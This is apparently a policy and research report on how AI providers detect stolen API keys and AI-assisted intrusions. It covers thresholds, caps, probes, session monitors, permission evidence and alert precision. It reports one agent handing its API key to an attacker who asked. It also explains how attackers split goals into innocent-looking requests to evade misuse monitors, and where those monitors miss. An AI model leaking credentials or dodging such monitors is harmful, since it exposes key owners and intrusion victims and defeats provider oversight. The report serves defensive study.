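METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed a theft before its model provider did. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in the app silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the open server in March 2026 and asked an agent for its API key, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

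METR gives several reasons for missing the theft for so long. Its staff were used to very high volumes and to strange error messages, many of which meant nothing. Their usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests rejected for exceeding the provider's rate limits. METR received no bill and could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. Staff eventually realised that the increase was not part of an evaluation, traced it to the researcher's server and alerted the developer. METR mentions no earlier warning from the developer, which had been supplying the stolen service at its own expense.

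Resale is usually discovered sooner. In the incidents Mandiant handled, charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million at some organisations before the attackers lost access. Jet Night has told its customers about several outages, which Google's researchers attribute to victims discovering the break-ins and cancelling their keys. If they are right, the victims acted, and perhaps noticed, before the model providers did.

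Thieves who use stolen keys for their own intrusions may therefore go undetected longest, because they use the model far less than a reseller with thousands of customers. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a handful of cases. The METR theft was expensive but still took a long time to discover, so the owner's habits evidently matter as much as the size of the theft.

### Signals of a different user

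Six kinds of change in the use of a key can point to a thief, though all of them can also have innocent causes.

| Signal | What a theft can look like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Network origin | Requests from a server that runs resale software | Travel, a new office or a new cloud supplier |
| Client software | A generic program in place of the owner's usual application | A new tool or an update |
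| Model mix | Use of models that the owner never switched on | A newly released model |
| Hours | Steady activity through the owner's night | Scheduled jobs or staff abroad |
| Volume | 500,000 calls in under eight hours | A product launch or a large test |
| Subject matter | An attack on a retailer from an unrelated company's key | A new project or a new employee |

Network origin and client software are good first checks because the provider can compare them without reading prompts. Unit 42 lists one generic client label and a set of network addresses as signs of malicious use in its cases. Neither signal is strong alone. Programmers often change tools, and Okta notes that criminals route stolen sessions through proxies to defeat checks for impossible travel, such as a login from Paris an hour after one from Tokyo.

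A provider can also compare accounts, which no key owner can do. If one address sends requests under the keys of thirty unrelated companies, each company sees only an unfamiliar address, but the provider can see that the same address is using all thirty keys. A lawful gateway that lets customers bring their own keys would produce the same pattern, but there are few large gateways, so a provider could recognise them. This comparison might have exposed GTG-50029 early. The hacktivist's requests blended in with each owner's traffic, but they passed through a proxy that the hacktivist ran, so requests under different keys may well have shared addresses.

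Changes to the account are another useful sign. Attackers with a stolen administrator login create new keys, remove billing limits and switch off alerts and logging, according to Unit 42. Sugue describes an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts while watching the victim's bill rise. Entro Security points to a credential that normally belongs to a program but appears in a web browser. Such events are rare enough in ordinary use that a provider could ask about each one.

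A sudden change in subject matter is the strongest signal when the thief is running an intrusion. A company that has spent a year summarising invoices has little reason to start scanning political parties' websites. But to detect the change, the provider has to analyse the text, at least with automated tools, and strict storage contracts with some customers may prevent it from keeping enough history for a comparison. The signal is also weak for customers whose subject matter changes constantly.

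### One threshold, two customers

Volume is the easiest signal to measure and the easiest to misjudge. Suppose a provider sends an alert whenever a customer's daily use is more than three times its average over the previous 30 days. If the owner's average is *m* and the thief adds *t* on a day when the owner's own use is average, the alert goes out when

*m* + *t* > 3*m*, or *t* > 2*m*.

A thief therefore has to use more than twice as much as the owner before the rule has any effect.

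The small firm in this example is a real software company in Mexico, described in Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). It normally spent about $180 a month, or $6 a day, on Google's AI services. In February 2026, a thief ran up about $82,314 on its key in roughly two days. The research group is invented. It spends an average of $20,000 a day, with single days ranging from $2,000 to $55,000, and its thief spends $28,600 a day, the rate of the METR theft.

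| | Small firm | Research group |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's average use per day | $6 | $20,000 |
| Alert level | $18 | $60,000 |
| Thief's use per day | $41,000 | $28,600 |
| Total on an average day | $41,006 | $48,600 |
| Result | Alert within a minute | No alert |

The firm's thief, spending at an even rate, uses about $29 a minute and passes the alert level almost at once. The research group's thief can continue indefinitely on average days. If the theft coincides with a large experiment, the total may pass $60,000, but the staff would expect high spending that day and might ignore the alert.

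The rule also becomes less sensitive as the theft continues. After three weeks, the thief's $600,000 has raised the group's 30-day average from $20,000 to $40,000 and the alert level to $120,000. A provider can avoid this by comparing current use with an older period that the owner has confirmed as normal, but a growing customer would then set off alerts constantly.

Changing the multiple only replaces one error with another. To flag the research group's thief on an average day, the provider would have to lower the alert level below $48,600, and the group's own larger experiments would then set it off. A fixed dollar limit has the same problem. A limit of $50,000 a day misses both thefts, while a limit of $10,000 flags the small firm's thief in about six hours but also flags the research group on most working days.

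The research group could make theft easier to detect by giving each project its own key. If the stolen key normally carried $200 of use a day, the same theft would set off an alert within minutes. The group could also tell the provider about large experiments in advance. METR recognised its theft by comparing the increase in use with its schedule of planned evaluations, which the provider did not have.

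### Making a stolen key less useful

Several controls limit the damage from a stolen key even if nobody recognises the thief. The main providers now offer most of these controls in some form, but customers usually have to switch them on.

*Scanning and revocation.* A provider can search public code for its own keys and block those it finds. Bitdefender's *Leaked Google API keys can unlock Gemini API access and surprise bills* reports that Google now blocks known leaked keys from Gemini. According to Truffle Security, the firm that drew attention to the problem, the Gemini API also began rejecting unrestricted standard keys on 19 June 2026. Google planned to end support for standard keys by September and replace them with credentials that by default work only for Gemini and that Google can block quickly after a leak. Anthropic lets customers disable a key they suspect has leaked and re-enable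 it if they were wrong.

Scanning finds only keys that are in public view, so it would not have found the key on METR's server or those in Okta's malware data. It also has to be fast, since resellers may start using an exposed key within minutes. Blocking a key also stops any application that depends on it. In a forum post titled *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, a developer complained that Google's restrictions after a leak were holding up an app on the day its testers were due to start. This is one customer's report, but any provider that blocks keys automatically will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

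OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes alerts, which send a notification while requests continue, and hard limits, which make further requests fail. Customers can set a hard limit for an organisation, a project or, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, a single key. The software company Torii says that OpenAI removed hard limits earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. Okta says that Anthropic also lets customers cap the use of a key.

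Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describes monthly spending caps for Gemini projects. The caps take effect after about ten minutes, and customers must pay for anything used in the meantime. At the speed of the Jet Night theft, ten minutes would cost about $20,000, which is still far below $1 million. A cap of a few hundred dollars would have prevented most of the Mexican firm's loss.

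Caps do much less against intrusions. A thief who needs only a few dollars of use a day can stay within the owner's normal budget for weeks. A thief can also use up the whole cap, which leaves the owner without service until someone raises the limit or the month ends. Caps can also block requests too early. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini customer reported about 15 hours of rejected requests after using less than half of the limit. An outage would cost many businesses more than a surprise bill, which helps explain why they rely on alerts.

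*Address restrictions.* A customer can limit a key to a list of trusted network addresses. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* rejects requests from any other address, even with a valid key, and Anthropic offers a similar control. This blocks most resale, because a gateway normally sends requests from its own servers. It doesn't stop a thief who has broken into one of the owner's machines and sends requests from there. METR's attacker had lasting access to the researcher's server and might have got around a list that included that server.

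The restriction suits a company whose programs run on a few fixed servers. OpenAI allows up to 50 entries, each an address or a range, and customers have to find the address each program uses to reach the internet. If they miss a backup system, it may fail when they need it. The addresses of people who work on laptops from home or on trains change too often for the restriction to work, unless all their traffic goes through the company's network.

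Anthropic lets customers set keys to expire after as little as three hours, and an organisation can impose a maximum lifetime on all new keys. A seven-day key would have ended the GTG-50014 affiliates' three weeks of access much sooner, unless they had stolen its replacement. It would not have helped the Jet Night victim, who lost nearly $1 million in under eight hours.

Customers can also do without permanent keys. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced a system in which a program proves its identity through a service the customer already uses, such as its cloud provider, and receives a temporary token. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar exchange. A leaked token soon expires, and the customer has no permanent AI key to leave in public code. But a thief who controls the program's server, or holds a permanent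 cloud credential that can obtain new tokens, can keep renewing access. The main drawback for customers is set-up time, because an administrator has to define which outside identities to trust and what each may do. A company with its own security staff can manage this more easily than a firm that spends $180 a month.

*Keys bound to a machine.* OpenAI offers customers a stricter version based on certificates. A program presents a certificate to get its temporary token and must also present an accepted one with each request, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is for iPhone, iPad and Mac apps. Apple's software confirms that the app is genuine, and Anthropic then issues a token that lasts an hour.

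Binding is the best defence against copying, but it can't be used to distinguish an owner from an intruder on the owner's machine. It also requires customers to issue, store and replace certificates, and an expired certificate can stop a working system. Okta describes a related technique that ties browser sessions to one device. Chrome for Windows can support it as of a version released in March 2026, but websites have to add support too, and adoption is at an early stage.

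METR's case also shows the weakness of optional controls. The researcher had put the key on a personal server, outside the systems that METR managed and monitored. Controls that users must set up correctly themselves are likely to be missing in such places. Google's decision to reject unrestricted keys is more promising because it protects customers who never read the documentation, although it also forced owners of older applications to change them.

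### Warning the owner without a finding of crime

Suspicion that someone else is using a key is enough to justify a duty to warn its owner, even without a finding of crime. In METR's case, the developer's records contained the whole increase in use, and METR's staff could work out that no evaluation explained it. A short message asking about the increase might have ended the theft in days.

Waiting for evidence of crime would delay many warnings and prevent others. A reseller's customer may be using a stolen key for ordinary programming, but the owner still pays for that use. If a contract bars the provider from storing prompts, the provider may never be able to show what the thief was doing. Unauthorised use of a key will often be an offence in itself, but a provider doesn't have to prove an offence before asking a customer whether they recognise a network address.

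A mistaken warning also does little harm. The provider sends an unneeded email, the owner loses a few minutes, and nobody outside the account learns anything about the customer. The provider can therefore send a warning on much weaker evidence than it would need to suspend an account or report a customer to the police. It could choose to suspend the key only if the owner confirms the theft, the key appears in public, or the owner has asked in advance for automatic suspension. Okta reports that some AI providers already log out users whose accounts show signs of theft and remove their stored payment cards.

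A warning, like AWS's emails to Bedrock customers, could tip off an operator who owns the account. This risk is small if the message goes automatically to every customer with a similar change in use and mentions only the change. An operator would learn that a new address had triggered a routine notice, but nothing about an investigation. A warning could do real harm if the provider already has good evidence against the account holder, so the duty would need an exception there.

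The warning must also reach the right person. A thief with an administrator's login may be able to read the account's messages or turn off its alerts. The provider should use a second contact, such as a billing address or telephone number that the customer supplied well before the suspicious activity began. If the customer is a gateway or application company, the provider can warn only that company, which then has to find the affected user.

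Owners would stop reading warnings if they got too many. METR's staff had seen so many meaningless errors that real signs of the theft didn't stand out, and METR has since worked to remove low-value alerts. A provider could send fewer warnings by requiring two signals at once, such as a jump in volume from an address the customer has never used. Under that rule, the research group's large experiments would not normally cause a warning, but a thief's traffic from a new server could.

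The warning could name the key and give the time of the change, the new addresses, the client software, the models and the cost. It doesn't have to contain any prompts, which may include data the thief stole from others that the key owner doesn't need.

Another reason to make the duty compulsory is that providers generally charge for stolen use as they would for any other use. Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse to recover the money. The Mexican firm had asked Google to reduce its bill, but Google had not done so when Tech Newsday reported the case. A provider that had to refund charges after ignoring clear signs of theft would have a stronger reason to warn customers quickly. A financial incentive may not be enough, though, since METR's provider was giving it the service for free and METR still noticed the theft before the provider did.

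Warning a key's owner does little for the organisations that the thief is attacking. GTG-50029 rotated among stolen keys, so it could have continued its campaign after an owner cancelled one. But once an owner confirms a theft, the provider knows that the unfamiliar sessions belong to someone else. It can then look for other keys used from the same addresses and examine what the thief was doing.

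## Recognising an intrusion from prompts, tool calls and account history

In many intrusions, no key owner makes a report, either because the operator pays for the account or because the owner hasn't noticed anything. The provider then has to find the crime among a very large number of lawful sessions that also contain code, commands and passwords. Having a strong model or a person read every session would cost too much, so a provider can run an inexpensive check on every request and examine the few that look suspicious more closely.

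### The detection chain

The table combines methods that several companies and research groups have described. A provider may skip a stage or change the order.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | Every request and reply, or the model's internal activity | A suspicion score | About a tenth of a second in one test; none if it runs alongside the reply |
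| Stronger classifier | Exchanges with a high score, plus the conversation so far | Allow, block or pass on | At least one more model call, if the reply has to wait for it |
| Session summary | The prompts, tool calls and results of a suspicious session | A short account of what the agent did, with supporting passages | None for the customer if it runs separately |
| Account grouping | Scores, summaries, network addresses and account details | Sets of accounts that may belong to one operation | Little for most requests, but a group may take many requests to form |
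| Human investigator | A group of accounts and the evidence on it | A ban, a warning, a referral or a closed case | Ten days to work out the extent of GTG-1002 |

The harness can run a tool call as soon as the provider sends it, so a check can prevent an action only if it finishes before the reply goes out. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run a check on the main path, where it can stop a request before the model produces its next token, or alongside that path, which adds no delay but may raise the alarm after the command has been sent. The later alarm is soon enough for a provider that only wants to open an investigation.

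The chain saves money because few exchanges reach the expensive stages. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the stronger classifier costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of exchanges goes on to it, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such a pair at Anthropic against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first check used about a third as much compute per request as the stronger classifier and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. Together they therefore used roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on everything. The first check accounted for more than three quarters of this, so the best way to save more was to reduce the compute it used.

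Misses also accumulate across the stages. If the first check flags 94 percent of intrusions and the stronger classifier confirms 90 percent of those, together they find about 85 percent. A session that the first check misses doesn't reach the later stages unless an outside tip leads an investigator to it. A provider can reduce these misses by making the first check oversensitive, since a false alarm there leads only to another automated check that the customer need not notice.

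### Text classifiers and probes

A text classifier is a language model that receives a conversation and a policy and returns a verdict or a score. It can return an explanation with its decision, and a provider can change the policy by rewriting the instructions. But it has to process all the text again, which can double the cost of the service if the classifier is about as capable as the model it monitors.

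A probe avoids most of this work by using numbers that the monitored model has already computed. As the model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train the probe on labelled conversations to convert these numbers into a suspicion score. In the simplest version,

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the model's size, at almost no extra computing cost.

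Anthropic's later system uses a probe for the low-compute first stage and combines a probe with a text classifier in the second. It flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic and used less than a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single strong classifier on everything. But it guards against requests about weapons of mass destruction. Intrusions are harder to separate from lawful work because many companies pay people to attack their own systems, while few customers have a lawful reason to ask for a detailed weapon recipe.

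In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind used cyber requests to compare probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they instructed to act as a text classifier. The table gives error rates for the probe they selected for further work.

| Test requests | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| *Lawful requests flagged* | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
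| Short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Attack requests missed* | | |
| Short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another AI model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Both detectors flagged lawful security questions at least nine times as often as ordinary coding requests. The probe did so partly because Kramár and colleagues, when setting its threshold, gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on a lawful security question. This weighting makes sense for a company with many more programmers than security specialists, but it puts most of the burden of false alarms on the specialists.

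The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the text classifier. Using the text classifier only where the probe was uncertain gave a lower weighted error than the text classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini. The study covered only what users sent to the model, so it didn't test whether a detector could recognise an intrusion from the agent's own tool calls.

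Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that included tool calls in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built a probe for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages and tested it on 6,282 other agent sessions, 2,828 of which contained harmful requests or actions.

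At a sensitive setting, the probe flagged 94.1 percent of the harmful sessions and 5.4 percent of the harmless ones. At a stricter setting, it flagged 80.2 percent and 1.0 percent. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model used as a text classifier, did nearly as well at the sensitive setting, but at the stricter one it flagged only 64.9 percent of the harmful sessions and 1.2 percent of the harmless ones. The text classifiers had an advantage on single requests outside a session. On these requests, at the sensitive setting, Kimi K3 flagged slightly fewer harmful requests than the probe but only about half as many lawful ones.

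The probe's results depended heavily on the source of the test sessions. At the stricter setting, it caught 92.1 percent of harmful sessions in the synthetic data but 72.7 percent in data from deployment, which is closer to what a provider would face. The sensitive setting flagged only 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, about a tenth of its false-positive rate on the main test. A provider that quotes a false-positive rate should therefore state which lawful customers' sessions it tested.

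Running the probe slowed the model slightly. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's four processors, output fell by 4.8 percent and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe cut the loss of output to 0.6 percent.

Timing was less impressive than recall. The first alarm came before any harmful passage in 10 percent of the harmful sessions, during the first one in 56 percent, and later in 28 percent. The other 6 percent had no alarm. If an agent can copy a database in two minutes, a late alarm may be useful only for the investigation.

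Only the company that runs the model can use a probe, because nobody else has access to the activations. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, AWS would have to run the probe. A probe runs while the model is answering, so it can be used even if a contract forbids the provider from storing the conversation. But the later stages would then have only a score to examine, not the text.

### Harm spread over many requests

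The framework behind GTG-1002 divided attacks into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. A session monitor addresses this by giving a language model the conversation so far and asking it what the agent is doing.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested such monitors on 582 harmful and 583 harmless sessions. In each harmful session, the user split a harmful goal into 3 to 13 innocent-looking requests. The tasks covered several kinds of misuse, including intrusions. The researchers allowed false alarms on up to 10 percent of harmless sessions. A monitor that received only the agent's current message flagged 78 percent of the harmful sessions. One that received the whole conversation and judged the agent's latest action flagged 94 percent.

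This takes a model call for every message the agent writes, and the text to process grows as the session gets longer. Another version first had a model quote suspicious passages and then scored only the quotations. It flagged 93 percent and needed two calls per message.

The researchers also checked whether the first alarm was timely, meaning that it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The whole-conversation monitor raised a timely first alarm in 43 percent of harmful sessions, and the quotation monitor did so in 50 percent. These figures are somewhat inflated. They fell by about 12 percentage points on average when the researchers chose the thresholds on separate data.

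Most of the badly timed alarms came early, often on preparatory steps. An early alarm does little damage if it only sends the session to the next stage of the chain, but if it automatically blocks the customer, the provider may have acted before there was any evidence of a crime. Even when the agent refused to take the first harmful step, the monitors that judged its actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of the sessions in most versions of the test. An investigator therefore needs to know what the agent did as well as what the user asked for.

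An operator can also divide the work among several accounts, so no single session contains the whole attack. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) introduced a test for this problem and a monitor that looks for related requests in separate conversations, but the monitor still often missed attacks split into small questions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, then built a version of the monitor that could run on live traffic.

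Their monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. It then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It adds the request to the group whose average embedding is nearest, or starts a new group if none is close enough. When the suspicion in a group passes a threshold, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they form one attack. The monitor compares each new request only with the groups, which are far fewer than past conversations. About 99 percent of requests had almost no extra delay.

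The researchers planted attacks on security exercises in simulated traffic that had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor stopped any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Groups of conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.4–3.1% |
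| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Groups of conversations | 65.8% | 1.5% |

Grouping helped in both tests, but Brown and colleagues found that its advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew. Even with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, harmful conversations were probably much more common than in a provider's real traffic. At a more sensitive setting, the grouping monitor caught 85 percent of attacks in the larger test and wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of harmless conversations. To catch as many attacks, the ordinary monitor wrongly flagged 9 percent of harmless conversations.

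Human investigators can use evidence that these automated groups leave out. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes clusters of ChatGPT accounts that wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through virtual private networks (which hide a user's location) and asked for similar political content. Many innocent people share the first two traits. The more specific evidence included work reports that operators had asked ChatGPT to edit. These reports described the operators' aims and how they managed fake social media accounts. OpenAI also found accounts on X posting the text and images that ChatGPT had produced.

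This kind of work is slow, and providers want to automate it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of fully automating attack investigations by 1 January 2027. Automation could speed up investigations, but it would not show whether the target's owner had agreed to the attack.

### Permission and the dual-use problem

A licensed penetration tester and a criminal hacker can send the same commands to the same kind of server. Both look for open services, try passwords and check what a stolen login gives them access to. The difference is whether the system's owner gave permission, and that permission is usually in a contract that the model never receives.

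The studies above don't measure how well a detector makes this distinction. Alfano and colleagues treated purely defensive work as harmless, purely malicious work as harmful, and dual-use techniques such as network scanning as harmful only when the purpose was malicious. A language model labelled the text by these rules, and the researchers left passages it couldn't classify out of both training and scoring. This is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it removes the ambiguous cases that a provider would find hardest. In the test by Brown and colleagues, the harmless traffic consisted of coding, web browsing and similar tasks, so their false-positive rate doesn't show how often the monitor would stop an authorised tester.

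In some of Anthropic's 2026 cases, the criminals' work closely resembled a professional penetration test. The operator behind GTG-50020 targeted live systems belonging to companies they were trying to rob, but kept a scope file for each target. In lawful testing, a scope document lists the systems that the client has agreed to let the tester attack. The operator also used an open-source penetration-testing platform, retested the agents' findings and collected them in a report.

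Even genuine permission may cover only part of what someone does. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which invite outsiders to report security flaws for a reward. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the same person had broken into and extorted. A provider that checked whether those companies had bounty programmes would have found that they did, and might have closed the case.

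A piece of evidence is useful to the extent that it appears more often in crimes than in authorised work. One can express this as a ratio:

chance of finding the evidence in a crime ÷ chance of finding it in authorised work.

The ratio is close to 1 both for a network scan and for a claim in the prompt that the work is authorised, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the work was permitted.

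*Target ownership* is more useful because someone other than the operator can confirm it. A provider can compare the target's address with public registers, or ask the customer to place a code on the website to prove control of it. This works well for companies that test their own systems. A consultant doesn't own the client's systems, so the client would have to provide the proof. Many targets also run on rented cloud servers, where the register names the cloud company. But a provider can check ownership at the reconnaissance stage, before the agent has entered any system.

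*Scope documents* can name the client, the permitted systems and the dates of a security test. A provider can check whether the agent stays within these limits, and if it attacks a hospital outside the listed addresses, an investigator has a specific discrepancy to ask about. But these documents are easy to forge, so the provider has to confirm them using contact details found elsewhere. Doing this for every test would reveal confidential work and slow it down. Vetting security professionals in advance would confirm who they are and reduce the number of checks, but the provider still wouldn't know whether each target had agreed to be tested.

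*Stolen data* is much stronger evidence. A tester usually needs only a small sample to prove that a database is exposed. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Some legitimate users also handle stolen data, such as an incident-response firm analysing what a criminal took, so the provider would need to establish whether the agent took the data or received it from the victim.

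*Extortion notes* are the clearest sign, particularly when they name a real victim whose data appears elsewhere in the session. Security firms write mock ransom notes for training, and novelists write them too, but neither normally has the victim's customer records. Detecting a note comes too late to prevent the break-in, however.

An account's history can be as informative as any single document. GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, using similar methods each time. A large consultancy might have thirty clients, but it is unlikely to start testing all of them in the same week, and it could easily name someone at each company who had approved the work. A sudden change from the customer's usual use, which may also indicate a stolen key, is further evidence of an intrusion.

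The strongest evidence of an intrusion, such as stolen data or a ransom note, tends to arrive last, so a provider that waits for it will make few mistakes but will often act after the damage. If the provider acts on reconnaissance, it can still protect the target, but it will disturb many lawful testers. It would be sensible to match the response to the strength of the evidence. An unexplained scan might justify questioning the customer or automatically limiting the agent, while a ban or a referral should normally require evidence that authorised work would rarely produce.

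### How known cases came to light

Anthropic says it detected GTG-1002 itself, which shows that a provider can find a serious intrusion in its own records. In other cases the first clue came from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, one of the services the scammers used to contact their targets.

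Once OpenAI knew where to look, it found plenty of evidence. The network had used the accounts to generate forged passports and legal notices, translate conversations with victims, and record workers' debts and fines. Some of the material suggested that the network was holding people against their will. OpenAI doesn't say whether an automated check had flagged any of the accounts before WhatsApp's message arrived. Either the checks missed them, or they raised an alarm that didn't lead to this investigation. These failures would need different remedies, because a better classifier can't help if nobody follows up on its alarms.

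An outside tip narrows the search from all customers to a few accounts, names or phrases, and it comes from someone who has seen a different part of the crime. WhatsApp could tell OpenAI about activity on WhatsApp, and Sysdig's records of JADEPUFFER contained details that a model provider could have searched for. Providers should therefore make a channel for such tips part of their detection process, with staff who can act on them.

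Many published accounts leave out how the investigation began. In its report on the Chinese influence operations, OpenAI explains what linked the accounts but not how it first found them. Anthropic often says only that it "identified and disrupted" an operation. Readers therefore can't tell whether a classifier, a key owner, a victim or a journalist led to the discovery. Providers could disclose this in general terms without revealing the threshold or the words that trigger an alert.

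### Why threat reports can't give recall, and what a blind test would add

Even a report of every case a provider detected would not show how many it missed. Suppose a provider detects 30 cases and publishes them all. Its recall is 75 percent if it missed 10 others and 10 percent if it missed 270, but the report would be the same either way. A longer report the following year could mean better detection, more crime or a decision to publish more cases.

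A provider can use outside tips to estimate roughly what share of criminal operations it finds itself. If it received 20 sound tips and had already opened investigations into 12 of the operations, it had found 60 percent of that group. The estimate depends on the tips being a fair sample, and they probably aren't. Victims of scams and extortion complain, but a quiet theft of documents may never be noticed. The count would still be worth publishing because it would separate the provider's own discoveries from cases that others brought to it.

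A blind test would measure recall more directly. An independent team would run a known number of operations through the provider's ordinary service, against systems the team owned or had permission to attack. The provider's investigators would not know about the test, but a few other staff would, so that they could stop it if something went wrong. Some operations would use one account and others several. A customer could also agree to give the team a key so that it could simulate a theft.

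The team could then count how many operations each stage of the chain flagged and how many reached an investigator. It would also record whether the agent had broken in or copied data by that time, and whether the investigators had connected all the accounts. These results would show where the chain fails. If the classifiers flagged nine in ten operations but investigators opened only three in ten, the provider would need more investigators or better summaries before another classifier.

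Existing tests cover parts of this. Brown and colleagues knew which attacks they had planted, but they used simulated traffic and no human investigators. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, which tests whether someone can get forbidden help from a model but not whether the company would notice a month-long intrusion.

The team has permission for every planted operation, so each is formally a lawful penetration test. To resemble crimes, the operations have to include signs that authorised work would normally lack, such as a ransom note or the bulk theft of invented customer records. The test would therefore measure how well a provider recognises visible signs of crime. The team should also include ordinary penetration tests without those signs and count how often the provider wrongly suspends or reports the testers.

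A small test would give only a rough estimate of recall. If the provider found 24 of 30 planted operations, its measured recall would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 63 to 90 percent. If it found 96 of 120, the interval would narrow to about 72 to 86 percent. Both intervals apply only to operations like the planted ones, so the team would need to base them on recent cases, including those that outsiders had discovered, and repeat the test as criminals changed their methods.

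## How many alerts would be false, and what reviewing them costs

A detector can find most intrusions and still flag mainly lawful customers, because few accounts are running an intrusion at any one time. No provider has published the share of accounts that are, so the example below uses invented figures.

### A million accounts and fifty intrusions

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 active accounts and checks each of them once a day. On a given day, 50 of them are running intrusions. The detector's recall is 90 percent and its false-positive rate is 0.1 percent. It therefore flags 50 × 0.9 = 45 criminal accounts and 999,950 × 0.001, or about 1,000, lawful ones, so

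precision = true alerts / all alerts = 45 / (45 + 1,000) ≈ 4%.

Only about one alert in 23 is true. When the base rate is this low, the precision formula reduces to a simple approximation:

true alerts ÷ false alerts ≈ base rate × recall ÷ false-positive rate.

Raising recall to 100 percent would add only five true alerts a day and leave precision below 5 percent. Halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision. For half of the alerts to be true, the detector would have to flag only about one lawful account in 22,000.

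Suppose a second stage examines the 1,045 alerts and keeps 90 percent of the true ones and 2 percent of the false ones. About 40 true and 20 false alerts remain, so precision rises to about 67 percent. Overall recall falls from 90 percent to 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9).

The next table varies the base rate tenfold in each direction.

| Intrusions per million accounts | True and false alerts, detector alone | Precision | True and false alerts after second stage | Precision |
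|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 and 1,000 | 0.4% | 4 and 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 45 and 1,000 | 4% | 40 and 20 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 and 1,000 | 31% | 405 and 20 | 95% |

The same system is therefore nearly always right in one case and usually wrong in another, and the provider can't easily tell which case it is in from the number of alerts. The detector alone would produce about 1,004 alerts a day with 5 intrusions and 1,045 with 50, and ordinary daily variation could hide that difference. The provider has to investigate a sample of the alerts to find out.

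The false-positive rate may also be higher than 0.1 percent. The probe that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged 1.0 percent of harmless sessions at its stricter setting. At that rate, this provider would get 10,000 false alerts a day.

Customers who do security work would also receive more false alerts than others. The two detectors that Kramár and colleagues compared flagged short security questions about 10 and 47 times as often as ordinary coding requests. If accounts followed the same pattern and 1 percent of them did security work, those accounts would receive about 9 percent of the false alerts with the first detector and 32 percent with the second.

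### When both stages make the same mistake

The 67 percent figure assumes that the two stages err independently, meaning that the second stage is no more likely to flag a lawful account that the detector wrongly flagged than any other lawful account. This is often unrealistic, because the detector flags the lawful accounts that look most like intrusions, and a second stage that checks the same text for the same signs will tend to flag them too.

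Suppose the second stage wrongly flags 2 percent of all lawful accounts but 30 percent of those the detector has already flagged. About 300 false alerts then remain along with the 40 true ones, so precision is 12 percent. If the second stage repeated all of the detector's mistakes, precision would stay at about 4 percent.

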